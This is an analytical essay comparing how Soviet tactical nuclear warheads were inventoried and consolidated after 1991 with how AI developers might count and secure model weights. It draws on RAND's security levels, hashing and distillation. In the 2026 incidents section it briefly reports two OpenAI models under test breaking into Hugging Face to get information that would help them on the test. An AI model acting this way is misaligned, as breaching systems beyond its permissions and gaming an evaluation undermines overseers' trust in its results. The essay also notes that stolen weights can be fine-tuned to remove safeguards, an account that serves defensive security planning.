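# Soviet tactical nuclear weapons, the Nunn-Lugar programme and the security of AI model weights

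## The Soviet arsenal in 1991 and the weights of AI models today

Tactical nuclear weapons are those with a shorter range or meant for battlefield use, such as artillery shells, mines, depth charges and the warheads of short-range missiles. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it had thousands of them at bases in several of the countries that took its place. Officers of the Soviet and then the Russian defence ministry had to do most of the work of finding out what existed, moving the weapons to fewer places, counting and guarding them, and persuading other governments that the count was right. From 1992 the United States paid for part of this work through the Nunn-Lugar programme.

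The companies that train the most capable AI models have a broadly similar job. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and copies of that file run on many machines at many sites, some of which the company does not own. Anyone who obtains a copy and has the hardware can run the model without the company's knowledge. Parts of the nuclear precedent may carry over, but a warhead and a file differ in ways that matter at almost every step of securing them.

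### Small weapons in fifteen republics

Range usually separates tactical from strategic nuclear weapons. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counted as tactical any weapon whose missile, gun or aircraft had a range of less than 5,500 kilometres. This definition covered the ground forces' nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles, the air-defence forces' nuclear warheads for shooting down aircraft, the air force's bombs, and the navy's cruise missiles and depth charges.

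Strategic weapons were easier for outsiders to track than tactical ones. They were kept in missile silos, on submarines and at bomber bases in only four of the fifteen Soviet republics, and the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union came with figures for each republic. The treaty did not cover tactical weapons, which De Andreis and Calogero estimate made up about 15,000 of the 27,000 warheads in the active stockpile. In early 1991 there were apparently tactical weapons in all fifteen republics. The army had probably removed them from Armenia and Azerbaijan before August 1991, because of the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, and from the three Baltic states soon after that. Ten republics still had nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up.

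De Andreis and Calogero observe that nobody before 1991 had seriously considered that a major nuclear power might disintegrate. If Soviet planners had considered it, they would presumably have built fewer weapons and kept them in fewer places, since a larger and more scattered arsenal is harder to control.

On 15 December 1991 Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, said on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons and did an excellent job, keeping control of 99 per cent of them, as many as 250 could still escape. This was only multiplication, although the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), a collection of declassified documents, presents it as a prediction. Cheney had no evidence that one weapon in a hundred would be lost, and his figure covered strategic weapons as well as tactical ones.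 His calculation does show that even a very good custodian of a stockpile this size has little room for error.

Tactical weapons were also easier to steal because they were small. To steal a strategic warhead, a thief would have had to get into a silo or a submarine and take it off a missile. A nuclear artillery shell has to be small enough for soldiers to load into a gun, so a truck can carry it away. Armies also keep such weapons near the troops who would fire them, so many were close to borders and in regions where order was breaking down. In September 1991 the CIA judged that the controls on Soviet strategic forces were generally adequate unless there was a major crisis such as a country-wide civil war, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. A local war might have been enough to make the controls on tactical weapons inadequate.

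The 12th GUMO was the main directorate of the defence ministry that stored, moved and accounted for nuclear warheads, first for the Soviet Union and later for Russia. Its chief engineer, General Sergei Zelentsov, said in December 1991 that every Soviet warhead and its principal components had a serial number, so that inspectors could register each one and follow it from production to dismantlement. De Andreis and Calogero quote him as an example of official claims of full control, but point out that the number of warheads remained secret. Zelentsov's statement may have been true, but foreign governments had no way to check it.

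Nobody has established the loss of a single Soviet warhead, although a claim about missing suitcase-sized bombs later drew wide attention.

The Nunn-Lugar programme, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, is named after two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. President George H. W. Bush signed the law that created it on 12 December 1991. The programme helped former Soviet states to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons and to reduce chemical and biological dangers. It had $400 million in its first year, and Russian, Kazakh and American personnel worked on it side by side. The National Security Archive gives it much of the credit for keeping Cheney's 250 warheads from getting loose. But according to De Andreis and Calogero, the last tactical weapons outside Russia had reached Russian territory by early May 1992, less than five months after Bush signed the law, so the most important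 move for tactical weapons was over before the programme had much time to contribute. This timing does not show how much the programme affected what happened to the warheads after they arrived.

### A model as a file

Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the code to run them, make up a trained AI model. The company that trains the model and controls its weights is called the developer. The numbers are useless at the start of training. The developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the system, and a program adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the model's outputs are good. The developer then stores the finished weights. To answer a question, a computer combines the words of the question with the weights in a long series of multiplications and produces the reply in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words.

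Model weights are very expensive to produce but cheap to use. In a report on protecting weights from theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent for a thousand tokens of output. At those prices, the money spent training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens, or over eleven trillion words. Both models are now old and prices have changed, but this gap makes weights worth stealing, because a thief can use the model without paying to train it.

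RAND estimated that the weights of a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time) took up terabytes, and expected them to grow. A terabyte is a trillion bytes. RAND counted this size as an advantage for the defender, because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block than a short message. The advantage is limited, since one terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

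A commercial developer can't rely on a single locked-away copy of a model's weights, partly because of the hardware. The chips that run AI models each hold at most a few hundred gigabytes of fast memory, so a model of a terabyte or more has to be split across several linked chips. Each group of chips can serve only so many users at once. To serve more, the operator loads the same weights onto more groups, across multiple data centres. Customers also expect an answer at any hour, and RAND treated this need for constant online availability as a hard constraint on how far a commercial developer can isolate its models.

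Serving the public is only one of the uses. RAND listed five environments in which a developer has to protect its weights:

- the cluster that trains the model
- the research environment, where staff go on modifying the trained model
- internal deployment, for the company's own use
- the public service, which customers' programs reach through an interface known as an API
- on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model itself.

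In the last case, a complete copy may sit on someone else's hardware. RAND's list of ways to steal weights also includes using an extra, less secure copy of sensitive data, which lets a thief bypass the main defences.

The Soviet army dispersed its tactical nuclear weapons because artillery units at the front could not use shells stored in a central depot. AI developers similarly distribute their model weights because a model cannot answer users' questions while its weights are locked away. In both cases, dispersal makes control difficult, and eliminating it would mean giving up some of the use.

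### What a thief gets

A developer has two main ways to restrain the people who use its model. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, and it can monitor the requests sent through its service and cut off customers who abuse it. Neither works once the weights are stolen, as Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 report, explained in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The thief can run the model on his own machines, where the developer cannot monitor requests, and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which is a short round of further training on examples of his choosing.

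*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that a thief who has stripped out the safeguards could redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. There is good evidence that safeguards can be stripped out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a long series of studies in which researchers undid the safety training of models whose developers had deliberately published the weights. They also note that nobody can recall published weights. A hosting site may take the file down, but everyone who has already downloaded it still has it.

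Besides the file, the thief needs computing power, some skill in machine learning, and the model's architecture, which is the layout into which the numbers fit. RAND thought that he might infer the architecture from the weights. Nevo called all of these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights oneself. That seems right for a state or a company, but less clearly so for a lone hacker, who would need a group of very expensive chips to run a model of several terabytes at a useful speed.

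Another doubt is that a stolen model soon becomes outdated. Rodriguez and Harris record Nevo's answer that this matters for economic or strategic competition between countries, because a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear, although it might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. It does not matter if the fear is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, since the old model can still do it after the developer releases a new one.

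### RAND's five security levels

The protection that model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. To give developers and governments a common scale, RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in. The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, scored how feasible each method was for each class, and defined a security level to match each class.

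| Level | What a system at this level can likely stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most professional attacks that are opportunistic, untargeted or of moderate effort | Many individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
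| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies able to run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, when they want one particular target badly |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 has all the protections of SL1 and SL2. Each level is defined by an outcome. RAND also listed measures for each level as an estimate of the minimum, but stated that the lists are not a compliance standard. The wording is more tentative for the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres, describes a system that "could plausibly thwart" attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

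Outsiders can mostly only guess where companies stand on this scale. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart put most frontier developers at the end of SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody states it publicly. Her estimate is consistent with Bengio and colleagues, who report that some developers commit to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, that others have made no public commitment, and that research indicates AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. If these assessments are right, a leading state that badly wanted a particular model could probably steal it.

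### The record so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, and none appears to have come to light in 2026.

In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recalled. The press reports it cites concern a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A leak may not be the same thing as a theft, but the distinction hardly matters for how many copies exist and who has them.

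Several incidents in 2026 resembled weight theft but were reported as other kinds of security breach. In April an unauthorised group gained the use of Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer, Anthropic, had restricted to about 40 companies to help them strengthen their own security. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating access through an outside vendor's systems, and that the group had been using the model continuously since its release. The group reportedly had access to a running model, and a company can shut off such access. In July two OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), the target was information that would help them on the test.

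The largest campaign used distillation rather than a break-in of this kind. In distillation, a company collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting the abilities of American models this way through millions of requests (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to such extraction. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods because the resulting model can mimic the original, but that model has different weights, and the copier never obtains the developer's file.

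A clean record does not rule out undisclosed or undetected thefts. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the great majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Most intruders of that class stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. A thief who copies a file also leaves the original in place, so the developer's model runs as before and nothing is missing.

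The main difference between weights and a warhead is that weights can be copied. When a Soviet officer sent a shell from Ukraine to Russia, Ukraine had one shell fewer. A stolen shell would have left an empty place in a bunker, and a shell that a plant had taken apart was gone. When a developer sends weights from one data centre to another, both may have them afterwards, and deleting one copy does not affect the others. Weights are still much more tangible than know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that ideas about how to train a model are found in code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can give some of them away, whereas weights are a single digital artifact that a company can isolate. The company can list, store and guard them, as the 12th GUMO did with its shells. Whether a method that worked on Soviet warheads would also work on weights therefore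 depends partly on whether it relied on the warhead being a physical object that could be in only one place.

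## Establishing what exists and where

Before anyone can guard a stockpile, somebody has to list each item, where it is and who holds it. In 1991 only Soviet officers could have compiled such an inventory for the tactical arsenal. Foreign governments relied on satellite images and occasional remarks by officials, and their estimates differed by thousands of warheads.

### Counts from outside

The estimate of 27,000 warheads for 1991, some 15,000 of them tactical, covers only the active stockpile. De Andreis and Calogero report about 32,000 for mid-1993, even though Russia was dismantling warheads by then. Their total is higher because it includes 17,000 warheads in storage or awaiting disassembly. Retired warheads are still worth stealing, so the active stockpile understates how many warheads need protection from theft.

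De Andreis and Calogero also repeat a reported peak of 45,000 active warheads in 1986. Handler (1999), in *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity*, traced that figure to Viktor Mikhailov, then Russia's minister of atomic energy. In February 1992 Mikhailov called 27,000 the lowest estimate of the arsenal. In July he said Russia had over 25,000 weapons, and in June 1993 he said the total had been over 40,000 at the start of 1986. These remarks don't strictly contradict one another, but in October 1993 his ministry warned that totals pieced together from his speeches did "not correspond to reality".

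American officials were not much better informed. Handler records that the CIA estimated in May 1992 that the whole arsenal held 30,000 weapons, give or take 5,000. In early 1993 the agency told the Senate that it understood the weapons' locations well but had no complete accounting database.

The CIA's uncertainty also made disarmament harder to verify. In October 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, promised to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles. *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), a memorandum from the Director of Central Intelligence that November, put the tactical stockpile at 7,500 to 15,000 warheads in 146 places and estimated that keeping the promise would mean destroying 4,000 to 9,000 of them. An outside observer who learned that 4,000 warheads had been destroyed could not have told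 whether the work was complete or less than half done.

Tactical weapons are hard to count from outside because most of their launchers also fire ordinary ammunition. The same memorandum lists some 9,000 nuclear-capable guns in active units but only 1,500 to 3,000 nuclear shells. For nuclear mines, which have no launcher, the analysts guessed 50 to 200. *Suitcase Nukes* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2002), by the arms control specialist Nikolai Sokov, gives a total of 700, citing Russian publications. If that is right, the American estimate missed most of the mines, which included some of the most portable tactical weapons.

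The estimates did not converge over time. Handler's compilation includes a Pentagon range of 6,000 to 13,000 non-strategic warheads in 1994. In March 1997 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, gave a range of 7,000 to more than 12,000, and a year later he gave 17,000 to 22,000. Russia can hardly have added ten thousand tactical warheads in that year, since it said it was destroying them. The commander called the later figure a "gross number", so it may have included retired warheads that the earlier one left out.

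Early errors can also persist in later estimates. Sutyagin (2012), in *Atomic Accounting*, noted that at least four estimates from the early 1990s differ by up to 10,000 warheads. Later analysts subtracted Russia's announced 75 per cent cut from such figures. That reduces a gap of 10,000 to 2,500, which is still more than the whole tactical stockpile in most recent estimates. Sutyagin instead counted the military units with nuclear tasks and worked out how many warheads each would need. His method gives about 13,000 for 1991, but it depends on assumptions about Russian assignment rules that outsiders can't easily check either.

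The latest estimate, in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), is that Russia had about 1,794 non-strategic warheads as of March 2026. Another 1,020 retired warheads of all kinds are counted separately. The total for non-strategic warheads is a sum of guesses for different parts of the armed forces. The table behind it, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), assigns 767 warheads to the navy, 488 to land-based aircraft, and the rest to air, missile and coastal defence and the ground forces. *Nuclear Notebook* (Kristensen, Korda and Johns, 2023) put the figure for 2023 at 1,816. The estimate rose between 2025 and 2026, largely because the researchers revised it after Strategic Command announced that Russia had "up to 2,000" such warheads. The researchers do not have high confidence in the number, and they warn that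 governments and researchers may be citing each other's claims in a circle.

| Estimate by | Year described | Tactical warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Director of Central Intelligence | 1991 | 7,500 to 15,000 |
| De Andreis and Calogero | 1991 | about 15,000, active only |
| Sutyagin | 1991 | about 13,000 |
| Alexei Arbatov, Russian parliamentarian, in Handler | 1991 | 21,700 |
| Pentagon, in Handler | 1994 | 6,000 to 13,000 |
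| US Strategic Command, in Handler | 1998 | 17,000 to 22,000 |
| Kristensen and colleagues | 2026 | about 1,794 |

### Serial numbers and split records

Soviet officers may have known how many warheads they had even though foreigners did not. If every warhead had a serial number, as General Zelentsov said, an officer who found a shell in a bunker could check whether Moscow's list placed that particular shell there, rather than just one of the same design. Some markings identify only a design. In the 1990s a Russian politician made public what he believed was the serial number of a small nuclear device, RA-115. Igor Valynkin, a later head of the 12th GUMO, replied that RA-115 was a production index, which denotes a whole type.

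Under a March 1992 agreement, Russian and Ukrainian representatives examined each tactical warhead leaving Ukraine and compared its serial number with the logs in Moscow. Sokov concludes that any weapon "entered in central logs" is very unlikely to have remained in Ukraine. The check could not have revealed a weapon missing from the logs.

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything listed is as stated, and complete if nothing has been left off. They can test correctness by inspecting the listed sites. Completeness is much harder to test, because they could find every listed item in order and still not know about a bunker that the list omits. To test it, they need to search other places or check the declaration against records kept by somebody else.

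Sokov's judgement that a loss was unlikely assumes that the original records were complete and accurate, and that officers checked every returning warhead against them. He also suggests, though he has no document that proves it, that there may have been no single, readily accessible set of records, because the 12th GUMO held some and the four Russian plants that built and dismantled warheads held the rest. This would explain why a Russian commission in 1996 had trouble tracing some weapons even if none was missing. For example, if workers at a plant dismantled a mine returned from a republic, the military log might show only that the mine had left the depot, while the plant held the record of its destruction.

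Zelentsov's claim and Sokov's hypothesis can both be true, since every warhead may have had a number without anyone having a complete list of them.

Split records slow down a search, but they allow one set to be checked against another for gaps. The Russian ecologist Alexei Yablokov argued that the KGB had held the small devices, so the defence ministry's records could not include them. Sokov finds this implausible, and points out that comparing the ministry's records with the plants' production logs should reveal any device the ministry had not listed. This check works because every Soviet warhead was built at a known plant.

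### What counts as a copy of a model

A developer knows which models it has trained, so it is in a better position than the CIA was. It may still struggle to say how many copies exist, partly because it first has to decide what a copy is. In arms control terms, it needs to define the accountable item, the thing the rules require it to list, locate and check individually.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store the weights of unreleased models, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The code is voluntary, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET notes. The registry is a sensible start, but one storage device may contain a single file or fifty, so companies also need a rule for what to list at each location.

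A workable rule would count any set of weights, in any format, as an accountable copy if it is enough for a thief to run the model or a close variant of it. This rule settles some cases easily, but others need judgement.

Training checkpoints are the most numerous. Developers save these snapshots of the weights during training so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. An early checkpoint is nearly worthless, but one from the last days of training may be almost as good as the finished model. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending models against hidden tampering, recommends storing a snapshot at every training step so that auditors can trace when a change occurred. For a two-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 200,000 terabytes, and the report acknowledges that a scalable method needs more research. Such an archive would also give thieves many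 more files to steal.

A developer could shorten the list by including only checkpoints above a capability threshold. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies its protections to "covered models", which are those that have passed a capability level set by the organisation itself. Under the same test, last year's model would stay on the list while its capabilities exceed the threshold, even if no customer uses it any more. Leaving it out would repeat the mistake of counting only active warheads.

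Compressed versions clearly count. Engineers compress a model by storing each number less precisely, for example in one byte instead of two, which halves the file with a small loss of quality. A thief might well prefer the smaller file. Fine-tuned versions count too when they contain a full set of weights. Some fine-tuning produces only a small add-on file, which is useless without the original weights, so the developer could record it as a component. Backups belong on the list even when encrypted, with a note of who holds the key.

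The part of a running model held on one chip can't answer a question by itself, so it makes sense to count the whole group of linked chips as one copy and list the parts under it, much as Soviet warheads and their principal components each had numbers. The rule also has to cover parts stored in different places. Otherwise a developer could store half of a model in each of two buildings and declare that it had no copy in either.

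### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a finished model called Heron, with a trillion weights. At two bytes each, the weights fill a two-terabyte file. The developer serves customers a compressed, one-terabyte version from three cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that a cloud company rents out. One customer, a bank, runs Heron on its own premises and has also fine-tuned its own version.

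Heron's situation is not unusual. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, describes commercial models running on rented chips, in shared data centres and at remote sites.

| Place | Who owns the hardware | Stored copies | Running copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training site | Developer | 1 full, 20 late checkpoints | 0 |
| Research cluster | Developer | 1 full, 4 fine-tuned | 3 |
| Cloud region A | First cloud company | 1 compressed | 40 |
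| Cloud region B | First cloud company | 1 compressed | 25 |
| Cloud region C | Second cloud company | 1 compressed | 15 |
| Backup vault | Storage company | 1 full, encrypted | 0 |
| Bank's data centre | Bank | 1 compressed, 1 fine-tuned | 2 |

The number of Herons depends on what is counted. The developer has one model in seven places, with 32 stored copies and 85 running ones, or 117 accountable copies under the thief's test. If each running copy uses eight chips, 680 chips contain some part of the model. Without a common definition, two developers could honestly report numbers of copies that differ a hundredfold. The American estimates of 1997 and 1998 may have differed for a similar reason.

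The developer relies on the bank for the entries about the bank's copies and, depending on the contracts, may have to rely on the cloud companies for some of the others. The number of running copies also changes with demand, perhaps several times a day, so keeping the count current is a separate task.

Now suppose an engineer in region B copied the compressed file to a spare disk while investigating a slow server, and forgot to delete it. An auditor could visit all seven places and find all 117 copies exactly as described. The list would be correct but incomplete, and the forgotten copy would probably be the least protected.

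The production logs of the four Soviet warhead plants could have revealed an unlisted warhead. Model weights have no equivalent record, because anyone who can read the file can copy it with one command. The nearest substitute is a log of every time someone read the file. Such a log helps only if it covers every route to the weights and the person making the copy can't alter it.

### What a hash identifies

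A developer needs to be able to check whether the file in region A is Heron. The usual tool is a hash, a short number computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a number written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on every machine, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. At a reading speed of two gigabytes per second, hashing the full Heron file would take about 17 minutes.

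*AI Integrity* recommends that developers periodically compare the models they serve, and their backups, with reference hashes. This would help them detect whether an attacker has replaced a model with a poisoned version. The method suits commercial models fairly well because, as *CloakLM* notes, the same weights stay unchanged across millions of requests, so a developer can keep using one reference hash for a long time.

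For counting, though, a hash is more like the production index RA-115 than a serial number. It identifies a file's contents, so exact copies, such as the compressed files in the three cloud regions and at the bank, share one hash. If a technician at the bank copied the file and left with the original disk, the remaining copy would pass the check. The inventory therefore has to record the device and its location as well as the hash.

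A developer could get closer to a serial number by making trivial changes to a few weights in each site's file, so that each file had a different hash. If an exact copy turned up elsewhere, the developer could then tell which site it came from. This would take some extra work with each model update.

Hashes can also help to find unlisted copies. The developer can scan its disks for any file with Heron's hash, and would find the engineer's forgotten copy in region B if the scan reached that disk. But a thief can very easily defeat this search by changing one bit, which changes the hash and leaves the model's behaviour as it was. Staff can also change the hash innocently by compressing, fine-tuning or encrypting the file, converting it to another format or splitting it into pieces. In the example, the 32 stored copies have 28 different hashes.

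This sensitivity is useful for controlling which software runs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for systems that hold weights to run only approved software, and hashes are one way to recognise it, since any altered program fails the check. In a search for stolen copies, the same sensitivity is a weakness, because the search misses any copy that has been altered. Investigators can instead compare a suspicious file's numbers directly with the original's, since light fine-tuning leaves most of them close to what they were, but they must obtain the file first.

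### What the list leaves out

Even a correct and complete inventory of weights would omit some of what allows a rival to build a comparable model. The inventory of Soviet warheads had similar limits. According to De Andreis and Calogero, Western governments in December 1991 wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear know-how as well as hardware. One of their study's main conclusions is that governments should establish a verified global inventory of warheads and weapon-grade fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. The study deals with scientists separately, as a possible "brain drain".

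Know-how about training AI models is the counterpart of what those scientists knew, and no developer can list every place it is held, because some of it is in people's memories. RAND's July 2026 study of such insights lists 44 ways to steal them. Its central recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people and systems have the complete picture. A developer can usefully record who has access to which project, but that record can't show whom those people have told. Know-how alone is not enough in either field, because a weapon scientist who emigrated would still have needed fissile material, and an AI researcher who changes employers still needs a great many chips.

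Counting only finished warheads also misses stored plutonium that could be made into more. The closest parallel in AI may be a model's answers, which a competitor can use to train its own model through distillation. The new model will not match any hash on record, and the developer's inventory will not change. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore lists outputs among the assets to protect, alongside the weights and the research. Protecting outputs is awkward for a commercial developer because it sells them to anyone with an account, whereas the manager of a plutonium store can weigh the material and treat a shortfall as a warning. The developer can at least record who has bought unusual quantities.

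The developer may also distil its own large model into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. It controls these smaller models, and any that exceed the threshold belong on its list.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer count the copies. It can record the date and hash of the release, but anyone can then copy the weights, and a licence does little to control what they do with them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly released models, gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military uses but whose models were allegedly put to such uses. Keeping published weights on a list of accountable copies serves no purpose, since a thief gains nothing by stealing a file he can download. Versions that the developer has since improved and kept private should stay on the list.

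## Moving weapons and weights to fewer sites

Once a custodian knows where its weapons are, the cheapest way to protect them is often to keep them in fewer places. Every depot needs its own guards and records, and each is another place where security can fail. Between about 1990 and May 1992, the Soviet and then the Russian army removed the tactical weapons from the fourteen republics outside Russia.

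### The first removals

The army had already gained experience moving warheads out of Eastern Europe. De Andreis and Calogero report that it brought home about 2,100 warheads for ground forces and 900 for air forces. It completed the withdrawal from Hungary in mid-1989, from Poland and Czechoslovakia in the first half of 1990, and from East Germany in August 1991.

The dates for the Soviet republics are less certain. De Andreis and Calogero date the removals from Armenia and Azerbaijan to before the failed coup of August 1991, and those from the Baltic states to just after it. Sokov, in his study for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, writes that the army began in 1990 and had cleared every republic except Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine by the beginning of 1991 at the latest. He adds that it usually worked in secret, apparently often without American intelligence noticing.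 He seems to have changed his mind later, since Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, write that the army had begun removing weapons from most republics but had not finished by late September 1991.

If the early dating is right, the army moved most of these weapons while its chain of command still worked. Even then, a crowd from the Popular Front, a pro-independence movement, blocked the runway of an air base in Azerbaijan as bombers carrying nuclear weapons were about to leave. Sokov writes that the troops had permission to use deadly force but cleared the runway with warning shots.

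### The pledges of September and October 1991

On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. The cuts did not depend on a Soviet reply, but he called on the Soviet Union to match them. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, explains that this appeal came mainly from worry about the security of Soviet warheads, especially the small and scattered ones. Parallel announcements also avoided a long negotiation when the Soviet Union might not last long enough to sign an agreement.

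Gorbachev learned of the plan only hours before Bush spoke, and he replied within nine days. An American delegation landed in Moscow on 5 October to argue for a positive response, and its leader soon received a copy of the speech Gorbachev would give that evening. Gorbachev said the Soviet Union would destroy the army's nuclear shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, remove tactical weapons from its ships and submarines, and move its air-defence warheads to "central storage".

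Koch thinks the promise to destroy weapons probably mattered inside the Soviet Union too. A republic might refuse to hand over warheads that would enlarge Russia's arsenal, but it would have less reason to object if Russia was going to dismantle them and the Americans were dismantling warheads too.

The American and Russian governments meant different things by "central storage". American officials pictured depots far from the bases where the launchers were. To the Russians, a warhead was in central storage if the 12th GUMO held it rather than the navy or the army, even if it had moved only a short distance. Sokov and Potter note that many of the 12th GUMO's depots could be at military bases, including naval bases with ships able to carry the weapons.

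The pledges also included no starting totals and did not provide for inspections. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, promised to destroy half of the air-defence warheads, a third of the naval ones and half of those carried by aircraft, but nobody outside Russia knew how many of each there were. The two sides exchanged progress reports for a time, until the Russian ones became uninformative and then stopped. Sokov and Potter still judge the pledges a success, and credit them with removing at least 25,000 American and Soviet tactical weapons from service, most of which the two countries have also dismantled. Their judgment seems fair with regard to speed, though the Soviet part of the total is an estimate.

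### Ukraine stops and restarts

On 21 December 1991, in Almaty, Kazakhstan, the leaders of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to move all tactical nuclear weapons to Russia by 1 July 1992. Those in Kazakhstan had left by January, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. Skootsky (1995) gives the most detailed record of the other withdrawals in *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*. On 6 February, the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, said that about half of the 2,200 tactical weapons in Ukraine had already left. Three weeks later, General Zelentsov of the 12th GUMO said that, outside Russia, only Ukraine and Belarus still had any, and that Russia hoped to finish the withdrawals in May.

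Ukraine suspended the shipments on 13 March, or on 12 March according to the Federation of American Scientists. Kravchuk said he had no adequate assurance that Russia would destroy the weapons. The acting defence minister of Belarus complained the next day that he knew little about where they were going. Some Ukrainian officers wanted to keep the weapons. Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who ran Ukraine's military intelligence in the 1990s, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that his service had sent the president a report opposing the transfer.

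In mid-April Ukraine gave way to strong international pressure, particularly from James Baker, the US secretary of state. The last weapons left on 5 May, eight weeks before the deadline.

The date of that last shipment is much more certain than the number of weapons Ukraine gave up. Skootsky gives about 2,000, the Federation of American Scientists gives about 3,000, and RFE/RL reports an estimate of 2,800 to 4,200. For all the republics together, De Andreis and Calogero give about 6,000 warheads in one chapter and 5,000 to 7,000 in another.

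### On the railway

Before a warhead travelled, technicians disabled it mechanically so that it could not produce a nuclear explosion. The American analyst Bruce Blair, whom De Andreis and Calogero quote, describes the other rules. A rail car carried at most two warheads and a truck carried one. Road convoys had air cover and an armoured personnel carrier between each pair of trucks, and the authorities closed public roads when more than three warheads were being moved. At two to a car, 6,000 warheads would fill 3,000 rail cars. No one has reported a serious accident.

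Moving weapons to safer places still exposes them on the way. In *With Courage and Persistence*, a history of the Nunn-Lugar programme, Harahan (2014) records that General Yevgeny Maslin, who then commanded the 12th GUMO, considered transport one of the most vulnerable stages in a warhead's life. Two Russian specialists, Arbatov and Pinchukov, estimated the traffic from the later journeys to the dismantling plants. They assumed that 3,000 to 4,000 warheads would be moved each year, 50 to a train, which would require 60 to 80 trains, each travelling for three to five days. They concluded that one or two nuclear trains would be moving through Russia every day, although their figures give an average of about one at most. Railway accidents were increasing at the time.

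### How mistrust improved the accounting

In most republics the 12th GUMO moved the weapons by its own procedure, and no other government checked the cargo against a list. In Ukraine the Russian and Ukrainian governments did not trust each other, so they checked serial numbers together against Moscow's logs. Sokov concludes that the accounting was more reliable in Ukraine, where relations were bad, than in the republics where they were good.

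The weakening chain of custody gave Russia a practical reason to want the check. Staff at Ukrainian air bases, some of which stored nuclear weapons, began to swear allegiance to Ukraine in March 1992, and staff at the 12th GUMO's depots followed in May.

The check may have covered fewer weapons than Sokov's account suggests. He dates the agreement to March, while Skootsky writes that the two presidents signed it on 16 April and Russia in Global Affairs gives the date as 18 April. By any of these dates, about half of the weapons had already left. Unless officials later checked the earlier shipments, the joint check covered only about the second half.

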